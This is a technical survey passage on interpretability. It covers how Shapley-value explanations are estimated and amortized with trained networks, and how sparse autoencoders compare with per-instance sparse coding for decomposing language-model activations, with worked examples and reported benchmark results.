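Write v(S) for the model's output when it receives only the features in the set S. Adding feature i to S changes the output by v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S). With d features, the Shapley value of feature i is a weighted average of these changes:

φᵢ = (1/d) × Σ [v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S)] / C(d − 1, |S|).

The sum runs over every set S that leaves out i, and C(d − 1, |S|) is the number of such sets with the same size as S. Each set size therefore has the same total weight, which gives the same result as averaging over all orders of adding the features.

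For example, a classifier might output 1 (negative) if a review contains "terrible" or "awful", and 0 otherwise. In a review with both words, adding "terrible" first raises the output from 0 to 1, while adding it after "awful" changes nothing. The Shapley value of "terrible" is the average of these two changes, (1 + 0)/2 = ½, and "awful" also gets ½. A search for the smallest mask would keep only one of the two words.

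Shapley values also avoid hindsight bias in the counting task. If the network counts whichever digits it receives and outputs 1 when the 8s outnumber the 1s, then for the input 8 1 8 3 8 1, each 8 has a Shapley value of 0.53, each 1 has a value of −0.30, and the 3 has a value of 0.

*An Odd Estimator for Shapley Values* (2026) lists four properties that only Shapley values have together when dividing a model's output among its features. The values add up to the total change in output, interchangeable features get equal values, a feature that never changes the output gets zero, and if two models' outputs are added, their Shapley values add too.

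Shapley values are hard to compute because the formula needs v for every subset of features, and each extra feature doubles the number of subsets. A census record with 12 features has 4,096, while an image divided into 196 patches has about 10⁵⁹.

### Different seeds, different words

In practice, people estimate Shapley values from a sample. Permutation sampling adds the features one at a time in a few random orders and averages the change in output when each feature is added. KernelSHAP runs the model on random subsets of features and finds the scores whose sums best match the outputs. Both methods' estimates depend on the random seed.

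To measure the effect of the random seed, Yang and colleagues explained a classifier's predictions on 500 restaurant reviews five times each and compared the word rankings.

| Estimator | Rank correlation between runs | Words shared among the top five | Seconds per review |
|---|---|---|---|
| KernelSHAP, 25 subsets | 0.04 | 0.43 | 1.92 |
| KernelSHAP, 200 subsets | 0.16 | 1.09 | 3.47 |
| KernelSHAP, 2,000 subsets | 0.37 | 2.45 | 33.40 |
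| KernelSHAP, 8,000 subsets | 0.63 | 3.73 | 123.29 |
| Permutation sampling, 25 orders | 0.84 | 3.41 | 183.72 |

With 200 subsets, a typical number, two runs agree on about one of the five most important words. Rankings are less stable for longer texts. GNNExplainer's runs also disagreed, but in that case several explanations were about equally good. Each word has only one correct Shapley value, and sampling more subsets brings the runs closer to it.

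Squared error can be small even when the rankings disagree, because it is small whenever the values themselves are small. Between runs with 25 subsets, the mean squared difference rounded to zero even though the rankings were almost unrelated. All three of the training schemes below minimize a squared error.

### Three training schemes

The most direct method is to compute reliable Shapley values for some inputs and train a network to reproduce them. Yang and colleagues computed their reference values by permutation sampling with 25 orders. On restaurant reviews, their network's rankings had a correlation of 0.61 with the reference, compared with 0.24 for KernelSHAP with 200 subsets, 0.51 with 2,000 and 0.70 with 8,000. On a second task, judging whether one sentence follows from another, the network's correlation was 0.42, compared with 0.60 for KernelSHAP with 2,000 subsets.

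A trained network always gives the same answer for the same text, but retraining it can change that answer. When Yang and colleagues retrained on the same data with different seeds, the rankings had a correlation of 0.76 on reviews and 0.77 on sentence pairs. When they drew a different tenth of the data each time, the correlations were 0.40 and 0.45. On reviews, two trained networks agree less than two runs of the reference sampler do. Running a sampler twice reveals its instability, but a user with only one trained network can't see how much retraining would change the rankings.

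Jethani, Sudarshan and colleagues (2022), in *FastSHAP*, avoided the precomputed values. They used the least-squares problem that Shapley values solve:

minimize the average of [v(S) − v(∅) − (sum of φᵢ over the features in S)]²,

subject to all the values adding up to v(all features) − v(∅). The average runs over random subsets, and a subset of size k has a probability proportional to

(d − 1) / [C(d, k) × k × (d − k)].

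KernelSHAP solves this problem separately for each input. With only "terrible" and "awful", it minimizes (1 − φ₁)² + (1 − φ₂)² subject to φ₁ + φ₂ = 1, which again gives φ₁ = φ₂ = ½.

FastSHAP replaces φ with the output of a network and averages the loss over a whole dataset. One training step works like this:

1. Draw an input, a class and a random subset of the features.
2. Have the network predict a value for every feature.
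3. If the predictions don't add up to the required total, divide the shortfall equally among the features.
4. Run the model on the subset, compare its output with the sum of the predicted values, and adjust the network to reduce the squared difference.

Jethani and colleagues proved that a flexible enough network trained perfectly on enough data would output the exact Shapley values. On census, news and bankruptcy records, KernelSHAP needed 1,200 to 2,000 model runs per input to match the trained network's accuracy, and the best sampler needed 200 to 500. Samplers have improved since then. *An Odd Estimator for Shapley Values*, for example, fits only the part of v that changes sign when a subset is swapped for its complement, which is the only part that affects Shapley values.

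Exact Shapley values were infeasible to compute for images, so Jethani and colleagues ranked regions by importance and measured a classifier's accuracy as they removed or added them. FastSHAP took 2.4 to 11.6 hours to train and then about 2.4 seconds to explain 1,000 images, which took KernelSHAP 7.6 to 18 hours. When both methods removed features in the same way, removing FastSHAP's top regions lowered accuracy faster on both image datasets, but keeping only KernelSHAP's top regions preserved it better on both. The tests therefore don't settle which method's values are more accurate.

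FastSHAP did badly when Yang and colleagues adapted it to text, with a correlation of 0.18 on reviews. They attribute this to memory limits, which restricted them to 32 subsets per text.

The third scheme also trains on precomputed values, but cheap and inaccurate ones. Covert and colleagues call it stochastic amortization.

### Why noisy labels can work

Let a be the correct value for some feature of an input, ã the noisy label and g the network's prediction. Write m for the average label that the sampler would give for this input over many seeds. The expected squared error against the label is

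E(g − ã)² = (g − m)² + E(ã − m)² + 2(g − m) × E(m − ã).

The last term is zero because the labels average m. The middle term is the noise in the labels, which the network can't affect, so the prediction with the lowest loss is g = m. If the sampler is unbiased, m equals the correct value a, however noisy the labels are. If the sampler is off by b on average, the prediction with the lowest loss is a + b, and more labels won't remove the error.

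For example, in the two-word review, permutation sampling with a single random order gives "terrible" a label of 1 if it comes first and 0 if it comes second. Both labels are wrong, but the prediction that minimizes squared error is their average, ½, which is the true Shapley value. The same averaging failed with masks from separate searches.

Covert and colleagues tested the theory on photographs divided into 196 patches, using three samplers to make labels. SGD-Shapley often had the lowest squared error of the three but was biased. Networks trained on its labels were less accurate than the labels on all four measures, whereas networks trained with the other two samplers were more accurate than their labels.

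A network trained on KernelSHAP labels from 512 subsets per image was about as accurate as KernelSHAP with 20,000. In another comparison, Covert and colleagues gave both approaches the same total computation. KernelSHAP used 2,440 subsets per image, while the network's labels used 2,257 and the remaining computation went to training. The network was more accurate with any number of images from 250 to about 10,000. With equal computation, FastSHAP was about as accurate as the networks trained on noisy labels, so its poor result on text was probably due to the limited number of subsets.

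### When pooling helps a particular input

The derivation assumes that the network can give each input its own prediction. In practice, each image has one noisy label, and the network can reduce the noise only by pooling labels from inputs it treats alike.

Suppose it averages the labels of n such inputs, each with independent noise of variance σ². One input's correct value differs from the group's average by δ. The expected squared error on that input is

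σ²/n + δ²,

compared with σ² for its own label. Pooling therefore helps when δ² is less than σ²(1 − 1/n), which means that the input must be less unusual than its label is noisy.

For most words in a review, δ is small and pooling removes nearly all the noise. But δ is large for the obscure restaurant name that the classifier has memorized. If the name's correct value is 0.8 and the network treats it like other names, whose values average 0, then δ² is 0.64. A sampler with a standard deviation of 0.3 would have an expected squared error of only 0.09. More sampling on that review reduces σ² further but leaves δ² unchanged. Shared training therefore helps most when the sampling budget for each input is small, and a long enough sampling run on one input will be more accurate than shared training.

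Pooling can also lower the average error while making most explanations worse. This happened when Covert and colleagues predicted Banzhaf values, which weight all subsets equally, whereas Shapley values weight all subset sizes equally. The network had a lower squared error than its labels but ranked the patches within each image less accurately than the labels did. A few images have much larger Banzhaf values than the rest, and a network can reduce its total error by fitting those images and predicting roughly zero for the others.

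Scaling each image's labels to the same overall size improved the rankings but introduced bias and raised the squared error. Shapley values mostly avoid differences in scale between images because they must add up to the change in the model's output.

### Heartbeats in a single pass

*GRAIL* shows how much accuracy a trained network can lose. It divides a heartbeat recording into the regions that cardiologists use, such as the sharp spike of the QRS complex, and describes each region by a few features. It then computes Owen values, a version of Shapley values that keeps each region's features together in every order. It removes a region by replacing it with a plausible substitute generated by a Gaussian process.

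The slow computation takes 17.9 seconds per heartbeat according to the main text, although the detailed timings give a median of 12.55 seconds. The trained network takes 0.035 seconds. The slow computation only estimates the values, using 128 random orders, but its estimates rank the regions almost exactly as longer runs do.

The faithfulness score is the rank correlation between the parts' values and how much the model's output changes when a generated replacement takes each part's place.

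| Data | Slow computation | Trained network | Best of four other methods |
|---|---|---|---|
| Synthetic signals | 0.872 | 0.556 | −0.114 |
| Synthetic signals with background variables | 0.921 | 0.694 | 0.595 |
| Heartbeats | 0.828 | 0.776 | 0.646 |
| Heartbeats with age and sex | 0.657 | 0.533 | 0.463 |

In the main text, the figures for heartbeats are 0.556 against 0.872, but in the detailed results those are the figures for the synthetic signals. The loss on heartbeats is therefore much smaller than it appears in the main text, though still statistically significant. The gap in the last row is not statistically significant, but it is based on only 20 recordings.

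An earlier network, trained with FastSHAP's loss, did far worse on synthetic data. It scored −0.183 on the plain signals and 0.003 on those with background variables, while the slow computation scored 0.620 and 0.784 on the same examples. Training had filled removed regions with pieces of other signals, while the test used generated replacements, but this mismatch does not explain the low scores. Training with generated replacements changed them only to −0.195 and 0.014.

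*GRAIL* suggests instead that the classifier's response to a replaced region in these signals is close to noise, leaving little for a single-pass network to learn. But the final network scored 0.556 on signals of the same kind, so the earlier design must have been part of the problem. The final version trains on precomputed Owen values and receives an extra input that records how the classifier's output changes when each stretch of the signal is hidden. Both changes were made together, so the results don't show which one helped. The extra input also requires new runs of the classifier for every heartbeat, so the network no longer relies on shared training alone.

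Two plausible checks would not have revealed the loss of faithfulness. The values from both networks add up exactly to the required total because a final step forces them to. On heartbeats, the final network's explanations were less faithful than the slow computation's, but they better covered the regions that cardiologists had marked (0.648 against 0.587).

### Training without Shapley values

*Fast Explanations via Policy Gradient-Optimized Explainer* (Pan, Moniz and Chawla, 2025) replaces Shapley values with a different target. Its method, FEX, scores a mask by dividing the model's output on the masked input by the number of features kept. A feature's importance is the sum of the scores of all masks that keep it.

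This target can credit features that the model ignores. For example, suppose a review consists of the words "terrible" and "the", and a classifier outputs 1 whenever "terrible" is present. Keeping only "terrible" scores 1, keeping only "the" scores 0, and keeping both scores ½. The target then assigns an importance of 1.5 to "terrible" and 0.5 to "the", whereas their Shapley values are 1 and 0.

Large inputs have too many masks to add up. FEX instead trains a network to output a probability of keeping each feature, samples masks from those probabilities, and uses reinforcement learning to make high-scoring masks more likely. But the expected score is highest when the network always chooses the single best mask. In the review with "terrible" and "awful", keeping one word scores 1 and keeping both scores ½, so this part of the objective favours dropping a word that the model responded to, just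 as erasure search does. Other terms in the loss, which reward randomness and tie the average importance to the class probabilities, may keep the network from always choosing one mask.

FastSHAP's loss needs only the model's outputs on subsets of the input, but Pan and colleagues inaccurately describe the method as depending on explanations from another method. They compared FastSHAP with FEX on photographs by removing patches in order of importance. With 50,000 training images each, accuracy fell faster for FEX when the most important patches were removed first (an area under the curve of 0.357 against 0.459, where lower is better). FastSHAP preserved accuracy slightly better when the least important patches were removed first (0.708 against 0.689, where higher is better). FEX did better on both tests after training on 1.3 million images, but Pan and colleagues found FastSHAP too slow to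 train on that many.

### What agreement with Shapley values tells us

If a network's predictions match the Shapley values, training has added no errors. Unlike a minimal mask, the explanation won't drop redundant words, and it can't contain an arbitrary code learned in training. Researchers can also measure progress by how closely the predictions match the Shapley values. *OperatorSHAP* (2026) extends the approach to neural operators, networks that map one function to another, by training on Shapley values at several grid resolutions.

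Whether the values describe the model well is a separate question that depends heavily on how v treats missing features. *Verified SHAP* (2026), which computes guaranteed bounds on a network's Shapley values, calls the definition of v a central question. For example, a model might output its first feature and ignore the second, in a dataset where the two are always equal and are 0 or 1 equally often. Both are 1 in the input being explained. If v fills in a missing feature with random values from the data, the first feature gets a Shapley value of ½ and the second gets 0. If v instead infers the missing feature from the one that remains, each gets ¼.

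Both answers are exact Shapley values, but the second credits a feature that the model never uses, because its v measures the information in each feature. FastSHAP uses this kind of v by default. The drawback of the first kind is that it requires running the model on combinations of feature values that never occur in the data.

Jethani and colleagues trained FastSHAP with three definitions of v on records from a bank's marketing campaign. It was accurate for all three, and samplers needed between 200 and nearly 1,000 runs of the model to match it. That accuracy can't show which definition to use. In *GRAIL*'s tests on synthetic signals, the same explanations from the slow computation scored 0.872 when generated replacements filled the removed regions and −0.184 with a cruder method of removal.

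A single number per feature also leaves out how features combine. The three classifiers below combine "terrible" and "awful" in different ways, but each word has the same Shapley value in all three.

| Classifier | Output with one word | Output with both | Shapley values |
|---|---|---|---|
| Either word is enough | 1 | 1 | ½ and ½ |
| Both words are necessary | 0 | 1 | ½ and ½ |
| Each word adds half | ½ | 1 | ½ and ½ |

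Someone deciding whether deleting "awful" would change the outcome needs to know which of these classifiers they have. The four properties that single out Shapley values don't help, because they concern how to divide credit. *Beyond Additivity* (2025) adds that these properties are hard to test and that people rarely check them. Shapley values also depend only on the model's outputs, so two models with the same outputs on every subset get the same values even if they compute those outputs in different ways.

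Agreement with reference Shapley values is an imperfect guide even to a classifier's outputs. On restaurant reviews, Yang and colleagues' network matched the reference values better than KernelSHAP with 2,000 subsets did. But masking the words KernelSHAP ranked highest lowered the classifier's accuracy more than masking the words the network ranked highest.

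## Sparse autoencoders compared with solving for each activation

Masks and Shapley values explain a prediction in terms of parts of the input. Sparse autoencoders (SAEs) describe the model's internal state at one layer for one token (a word or piece of a word). This state is a list of numbers called an activation. In the small language model GPT-2, an activation has 768 numbers, and a single number seldom corresponds to anything a person could name.

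The usual explanation is superposition. On this hypothesis, a model represents each feature, such as "this text is French" or "this word starts with S", as a direction in the space of activations, and it has more features than the space has dimensions. An activation x is then a weighted sum of feature directions:

x = z₁d₁ + z₂d₂ + … + z_N d_N.

Each d is the direction of a feature, and each z is that feature's strength. Only 768 directions in GPT-2's space can all be at right angles, but far more fit if they can overlap slightly. The overlaps cause little confusion as long as only a few features are active at once. The directions together form the dictionary, D, and the strengths form the sparse code, z, in which nearly all values are zero.

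Sparse coding, a method from the 1990s, finds the code by optimizing for each activation separately:

z(x) = the z that minimizes ‖x − Dz‖² + λ × (sum of the sizes of the strengths).

To also learn the dictionary, it alternates between finding codes with the dictionary fixed and improving the dictionary with the codes fixed. The objective has the same form as the one for masks, but it compares activations rather than the model's outputs. A low score therefore doesn't guarantee that the model would behave the same way if the reconstruction replaced the original activation.

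An SAE replaces the optimization with one linear map and a threshold at zero:

z = ReLU(Wx + b).

Training adjusts the encoder (W and b) and the dictionary together on the same kind of objective. *The Independence Prior of SAEs Fragments Visual Concepts* (2026) defines an SAE as amortized sparse inference. Both methods use one dictionary for the whole dataset, so the distinction between per-instance and amortized applies only to the code.

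The encoder is much faster. On one graphics processor, an encoder in *Expander Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) processed about 1.8 million tokens per second, while a search using the same dictionary processed 13,000.

### A feature that one pass misses

Take activations with just two numbers and three features of length 1, at 0, 45 and 90 degrees:

d₁ = (1, 0), d₂ = (0.71, 0.71), d₃ = (0, 1).

Only one feature is active at a time, at any strength up to 1. Suppose the SAE has a unit for the middle feature, d₂, that fires when w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + b is above zero and must not fire when d₁ or d₃ is active.

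1. At full strength, d₁ gives the sum w₁ + b, so w₁ can be at most −b. The same goes for w₂ because of d₃.
2. The offset b can't be positive, or the unit would fire when d₁ or d₃ is very weak.
3. At strength s, d₂ gives 0.71s × (w₁ + w₂) + b, which is at most −b × (1.41s − 1).
4. This is above zero only if s is greater than 1/1.41, or about 0.71.

Training cannot fix this. A unit that stays inactive on the other two features also stays inactive on the middle one, d₂, whenever its strength is below 0.71. A unit with a lower threshold would also activate on d₂'s neighbours.

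A search avoids this problem. When d₂ is active at strength 0.5, the activation is (0.35, 0.35). The dictionary can reproduce that exactly with d₂ at 0.5, or with d₁ and d₃ at 0.35 each. The strengths add up to 0.5 in the first case and 0.71 in the second, so the penalty is smaller with d₂, and the search correctly selects it. The penalty also shrinks the strength of d₂ a little, to 0.45 if λ is 0.1.

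This example only illustrates the general result, which concerns codes with at least two active features. If two features could be active here, the activation (0.35, 0.35) might come from d₁ and d₃, and no method could identify the code from the activation because two dimensions are too few to determine it.

### The theorem

O'Neill, Gumran and Klindt (2024), in *Compute Optimal Inference and Provable Amortisation Gap in Sparse Autoencoders*, proved that an SAE's encoder falls short even when the activation does determine the code. Their theorem has these conditions:

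- There are N features, and each activation has M numbers, with M smaller than N.
- Up to K features can be active at once, in any combination and at any strength, and K is at least 2.
- M is at least K log(N/K), and the dictionary has the restricted isometry property, which roughly means that different sparse codes never produce nearly the same activation. A good enough search can then recover the code.

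Under these conditions, an encoder consisting of one linear map and a threshold must have an amortization gap.

The proof uses linearity, which means that a unit's sum for two features together equals the total of its sums for each alone. Suppose an encoder gets every code right and, for simplicity, has no offsets. When only feature A is active, at strength 1, unit B's sum has to be zero or less, say −c. When only feature B is active, at strength 1, unit B's sum has to be 1. When both are active, the sum is therefore 1 − c. But B is still active at strength 1, so the sum has to be 1 and c must be zero. The same holds for every pair, so each unit's sum must be zero for every feature except its own. That requires N independent sums, but an activation with M numbers allows only M, so the encoder must get some codes wrong when N is greater than M.

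The theorem rules out exact recovery of every allowed code, but it doesn't establish how large the gap is or how often it matters. Earlier results showed that a one-pass encoder can recover most codes with high probability if the codes are random and its weights start close to the true dictionary. O'Neill and colleagues point out that these results are compatible with the theorem, and that it doesn't apply to encoders with several layers or repeated passes.

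In *Inference and Learning in Sparse Autoencoders as Natural Gradient Flow*, Vafaii, Rao and colleagues (2026) extended the result to noisy activations. Assuming that features switch on independently, they proved that no function of a single weighted sum gives the exact probability that a feature is active if its direction partly overlaps another's. This is because evidence for one feature can weaken the case for another. Wet grass suggests that someone ran the sprinkler, but much less if the roof is wet too, since rain would account for both. How much the wet grass counts depends on the other evidence, and a fixed weighted sum can't in general reflect that.

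This covers most SAEs in use, including those with ReLU and those with JumpReLU, which outputs zero below a threshold and the full sum above it. It doesn't cover TopK SAEs, which keep the k largest sums, because whether one feature is active then depends on all the others. In the plane, an encoder that kept only the largest of the three sums would identify d₂ at any strength.

### Tests with known features

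O'Neill and colleagues measured the gap on artificial activations of 8 numbers each, made from 16 features with three active at a time. They scored each method from 0 to 1 by how well the feature strengths it produced correlated with the true ones.

When both were trained directly on the true codes, an encoder with a hidden layer of 1,024 units scored about 0.1 higher than the SAE's encoder. The gap was slightly larger with 1,000 features, 20 of them active, and 200 numbers per activation. Because both encoders learned from the right answers, the comparison isolates the weakness of the one-pass design.

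When only the true dictionary was supplied, the deeper encoder was nearly 10% better than the SAE's encoder. A search on each activation, starting from the SAE's code, did best.

The result changed when the methods also had to learn the dictionary. A search that used the SAE's dictionary now did about as well as the SAE, while sparse coding, which learned its dictionary through searches, did over 10% better than either. So the SAE's dictionary seems to have been the limiting factor, though O'Neill and colleagues caution that a better search algorithm might have done better with that dictionary. Part of sparse coding's lead may also come from the SAE's encoder ending in ReLU, which can't output negative numbers. The true strengths followed a normal distribution, so half were negative.

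They also made some features much more common than others, as in real language models. Sparse coding remained ahead, but by less.

### A test on GPT-2

Nobody knows the true features of a real model, so researchers rely on indirect tests. In *Sign-Aware Gated Sparse Autoencoders*, Wieciech, Awrahman and colleagues (2026) note that SAEs trained on the same data from different starting points can recover substantially different sets of features. They treat a dictionary as one useful decomposition among several.

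O'Neill and colleagues trained three methods on GPT-2's layer 9 activations, using 406 million tokens of web text and dictionaries of 16,896 features. One was an ordinary SAE and another had an encoder with a hidden layer. The third was a form of sparse coding that took 100 optimization steps for each batch of activations.

To test how interpretable the features were, they picked 500 at random from each dictionary. The language model GPT-4o received the ten tokens that activated a feature most strongly and the output words that the feature most promoted or suppressed, then wrote a short description of the feature. A second copy of GPT-4o received only the description and some new examples, and predicted which examples would activate the feature. The F1 score measures how accurate those predictions were.

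| Method | Reconstruction error | Average active features | Features never active | Median F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAE | 0.061 | 35.7 | 11% | about 0.6 |
| Deeper encoder | 0.055 | 31.1 | 22% | 0.83 |
| Sparse coding | 0.070 | 18.6 | none | about 0.6 |

The deeper encoder, which is still an amortized method, reconstructed activations more accurately with fewer active features, and its features were much easier to describe. Sparse coding, the only method tested that solved for each activation, produced features that were no easier to interpret than the SAE's. O'Neill and colleagues think this is probably because they hadn't tuned sparse coding for data on this scale, and they don't know why the deeper encoder did so well. The test therefore supports using a stronger encoder over a weak one, but doesn't support using per-instance codes.

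### Does a weak encoder leave out features the model doesn't use?

According to O'Neill and colleagues, researchers chose such simple encoders on purpose. In *Towards Monosemanticity*, Bricken and colleagues (2023) were concerned that more powerful methods might extract features that the model does not use. Like these encoders, a model's later layers process activations through weighted sums and simple nonlinear functions. If only a long search can find a feature, those layers may be unable to detect it, and the feature may be a pattern in the data that plays no part in the model's computation.

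This resembles Dabkowski and Gal's view of shared masking networks as regularizers, but it has a better basis because an SAE learns its dictionary and encoder together, whereas a masking network explains a classifier that is already trained. A weak encoder can therefore push the dictionary towards features that are easy to read, much as Shu and colleagues' weakened encoders improved their generative models.

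The weak point is the inference that a model doesn't use a feature because the feature is hard to isolate. A later layer can respond to a feature without isolating it. In the plane, a unit that adds the two coordinates receives 0.71 when d₂ is active at strength 0.5. It would also respond to d₁ and d₃, but removing d₂ would still change what it computes. So a model can use a feature at strengths where no single SAE unit could detect it without confusing it with others. O'Neill and colleagues add that activations result from many rounds of computation, which makes a single linear step look too restrictive.

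They take their GPT-2 result to refute the assumption that interpretable features need simple encoders. The result does count against that assumption, but Bricken and colleagues were concerned with whether the model uses a feature. A feature can have a clear description, and so a high F1, without affecting anything the model does. Testing whether the model uses a feature requires changing the feature and seeing whether the output changes accordingly.

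The timing of the search also matters, because the search changes the dictionary only if it runs during training. A search that replaces the encoder afterwards still uses the dictionary learned with the weak encoder.

### Searching with a finished dictionary

Inference-time optimization keeps a trained SAE's dictionary, discards its encoder and solves for the code of each new activation.

Solving for each activation reliably improves reconstruction. *Expander Sparse Autoencoders* studies compact dictionaries in which each feature has only a few nonzero entries. On larger models, most of these dictionaries' shortfall in reconstruction came from the encoder, and a search on the frozen dictionary largely removed it. The search is much slower than the encoder, so the paper recommends it only for offline analysis.

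It is less clear that the features become more useful. Sun, Wang and Hu (2026), in *The Price of Amortized inference in Sparse Autoencoders*, compared three ways of finding codes: the ordinary encoder, a semi-amortized method that starts from the encoder's code and refines it with a few steps of search, and a per-instance search from scratch. They were interested in four common faults of SAEs:

- **Dead features** are never active.
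- **Dense features** are active on a large share of all inputs.
- **Splitting** spreads one concept over several features.
- **Absorption** leaves a general feature silent in cases where a more specific one is active.

*A is for Absorption* (2024) found absorption in every language-model SAE it tested, including hundreds of publicly available ones. In one of its examples, the word "short" should activate both a feature for "starts with S" and a feature for "short". If the direction for "short" contains some of the direction for "starts with S", one active feature reconstructs the activation as well as two would, with a lower sparsity penalty. The "starts with S" feature then looks reliable but doesn't activate on "short", for no apparent reason.

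Sun and colleagues found that making an SAE sparser usually worsened several of these faults at once. They attribute the faults to amortization because relying less on the encoder significantly improved various measures of the faults.

The detailed results are more mixed, as Vafaii and colleagues point out. On one type of SAE, refining the codes improved reconstruction but barely changed how well features predicted labelled concepts. Searching from scratch worsened splitting on an SAE for the language model Gemma and increased the number of dead features on some SAEs for another model, Pythia. On Pythia-160M, however, both refining and searching from scratch made features more selective and generally made interventions on them more effective. The effect on interventions is the most relevant to Bricken and colleagues' concern, and it suggests that the search was not selecting features the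 model ignores.

Sun and colleagues also proposed LocA-SAE, a compromise that needs less compute. It divides the features into groups and gives each group its own encoder. It left no dead features on Gemma, but its features predicted labelled concepts less well than a standard SAE's did.

Removing the encoder did not eliminate these faults, which suggests that amortization is not their only cause. Some of the trouble probably lies in the dictionary. Barin-Pacela, Joshi and colleagues (2026) reached the same conclusion from controlled experiments in *Stop Probing, Start Coding*.

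### Learning the dictionary with matching pursuit

Costa, Fel and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders*, ran a search during training as well. Their MP-SAE uses matching pursuit, an algorithm from 1993, in place of an encoder:

1. Start with the whole activation (minus a constant offset) as the residual, the part that still needs explaining.
2. Find the feature whose direction best matches the residual.
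3. Set that feature's strength to the size of the match, and subtract its contribution from the residual.
4. Repeat for a fixed number of steps.

Each choice depends on what the earlier choices have explained. The residual never grows. The method needs no encoder weights because it compares the residual directly with the dictionary.

Costa and colleagues argue that one-pass encoders push SAEs towards dictionaries whose features barely overlap, because a single pass is guaranteed to recover the code only if the largest overlap is small. Real concepts may overlap a good deal. On images of handwritten digits, the MP-SAE learned a dictionary with more overlap than those of four one-pass SAEs, but the features it selected for any one image overlapped less. With 1,000 features, its reconstructions were better at every level of sparsity. With ten active features per image, its reconstructions kept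 improving as the dictionary grew, while those of the one-pass SAEs levelled off. Its early steps tended to select features that look like whole digits, and its later steps added pen strokes.

A related method, *Inference-Time Decomposition of Activations (ITDA)* (2025), saves time in training rather than in use. It builds its dictionary from stored activations, repeatedly adding those that the current dictionary reconstructs worst, and then runs matching pursuit on new activations. With a million training tokens, it matched SAEs trained on hundreds of millions, which reduced training time for GPT-2 from hours to minutes.

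Chanin (2025), in *Training Matching Pursuit SAEs on LLMs*, tested whether MP-SAEs help with a language model. Chanin trained them on 300 million tokens of activations from Gemma-2-2B, with dictionaries of about 32,000 features, and compared them with two kinds of one-pass SAE that had the same average number of active features (85 or 265). Each step of matching pursuit takes as much computation as the whole encoder of an ordinary SAE. Training an ordinary SAE took about two hours. Training an MP-SAE took around a day with a cap on the number of steps and could exceed 100 hours without the cap.

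The MP-SAEs reconstructed activations better in every comparison and had no dead features. But they did worse on sparse probing, which measures how well a simple classifier can detect a labelled concept from only a few features. The test covered more than 140 datasets, and they did worse whether the classifier used one feature or 16. They also had much more absorption than the one-pass SAEs, although they were designed partly to handle general and specific features together.

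Chanin's explanation is that absorption improves reconstruction with a limited number of active features, so a more flexible method can exploit it more. For the word "short", for example, matching pursuit will probably select the "short" feature first. If that direction already contains part of "starts with S", subtracting it leaves nothing for the general feature to explain. The result scores better even though it is a worse description, much as when erasure search keeps one 8 out of five relevant digits.

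Chanin trained only a few MP-SAEs and doesn't consider the analysis rigorous. Still, the result fits the idea that a weak encoder protects the dictionary during training. The result doesn't show that Gemma doesn't use the extra features, because probing and absorption scores compare features with human labels, and Chanin found the benchmark's intervention tests too slow to run on MP-SAEs.

### A search that did produce better features

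Vafaii, Chanin and colleagues have since obtained better features with per-instance codes. Their method, BeFOND, has no encoder. It finds each code through repeated updates in which overlapping features suppress one another, so a feature becomes less active when another already explains the same part of the activation. In ordinary dictionary training, a feature active on one input in a thousand has only a thousandth as much influence on the average update as one that is always active. BeFOND compensates for this, so it can learn rare features about as fast as common ones.

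They tested it on the same layer of Gemma-2-2B as Chanin. In addition to sparse probing, they ran RAVEL, which tests whether one attribute that the model represents, such as the country a city is in, can be changed without disturbing the others. The RAVEL score averages how often the intended change succeeds and how well the other attributes are preserved. The table gives the results for dictionaries of about 524,000 features.

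| Method | Training tokens | Accuracy with one feature | RAVEL score |
|---|---|---|---|
| BeFOND | 50 million | 0.789 | 0.827 |
| One-pass SAEs, same training data | 50 million | 0.774 (Matryoshka) | 0.748 (BatchTopK) |
| Gemma Scope, one-pass | 8 billion | 0.774 | 0.756 |
| Mean-field, per-instance | 50 million | 0.751 | 0.685 |

The advantage in probing is small, and the methods were even closer with five features. The RAVEL result is stronger evidence against the argument for weak encoders. BeFOND's features made the intended change more often than BatchTopK's (0.800 against 0.719) and preserved other attributes better (0.854 against 0.776). That would be hard to explain if BeFOND's search were finding features that Gemma doesn't use.

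But the mean-field method also searches for each code, using 20 steps where BeFOND uses 10, and it came last on both tests. It learned its dictionary with a standard optimizer. On artificial data, Vafaii and colleagues found that BeFOND recovered the true features less well when they removed the suppression between overlapping features, particularly when the overlaps were large. It also did worse when they replaced both of its update rules with ordinary gradient descent. Solving for each activation seems to help only if the method also learns a good dictionary.

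## Sparse codes for feature combinations absent from training

In the comparisons so far, the test activations resembled the training data. Real inputs also combine familiar features in new ways, and an encoder that has learned which features usually occur together may get these wrong. *Stop Probing, Start Coding* tests this with a compositional shift, where every feature occurs in training but some combinations occur only in the test. In the smallest case, features 1 and 2 occur together in training, as do features 2 and 3, but features 1 and 3 occur together only in the test.

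### Right on every familiar activation

In this example, three feature directions of length 1, d₁, d₂ and d₃, lie in a plane at 0, 120 and 240 degrees. They add up to zero, so d₃ = −d₁ − d₂. Feature strengths are never negative, and an SAE has a unit for feature 1 that gives the correct strength on every training activation.

1. On mixtures of features 1 and 2, the unit has to output z₁, the strength of feature 1. Its weighted sum must therefore be 1 for d₁ and 0 for d₂, with no offset.
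2. Because d₃ = −d₁ − d₂, its sum for d₃ must be −1.
3. On mixtures of features 2 and 3, the sum is −z₃. ReLU turns this into zero, which is correct.
4. On the new mixture of features 1 and 3, the sum is z₁ − z₃, which is wrong.

If feature 1 has strength 1 and feature 3 has strength 0.5, the unit for feature 1 outputs 0.5. The unit for feature 3 similarly computes z₃ − z₁ and outputs zero. The code then shows a weak feature 1 and no feature 3, an error that training could not have corrected because the combination never appeared there.

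A search with the right dictionary finds the correct code for this activation. Adding the same amount t to all three strengths leaves the activation unchanged, so the codes that reproduce it exactly are (1 + t, t, 0.5 + t). The total strength is lowest at t = 0, where only features 1 and 3 are active. The training combinations affect the search only through the dictionary.

The same error affects linear probes, which are linear classifiers trained on labelled activations. A probe that detects when feature 1 is stronger than 0.5 can be perfect on the training mixtures, but on the new mixture it responds only if z₁ − z₃ is above 0.5. If both strengths are spread evenly between 0 and 1, it misses three quarters of the cases it should detect. Barin-Pacela and colleagues derived the accuracy for other angles and confirmed it in simulations. They point out that such a probe would wrongly classify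 dangerous cases as safe.

No single unit can get feature 2 right even on familiar mixtures. O'Neill and colleagues proved that this kind of shortfall exists. A larger encoder can remove it and can also handle the new mixture correctly.

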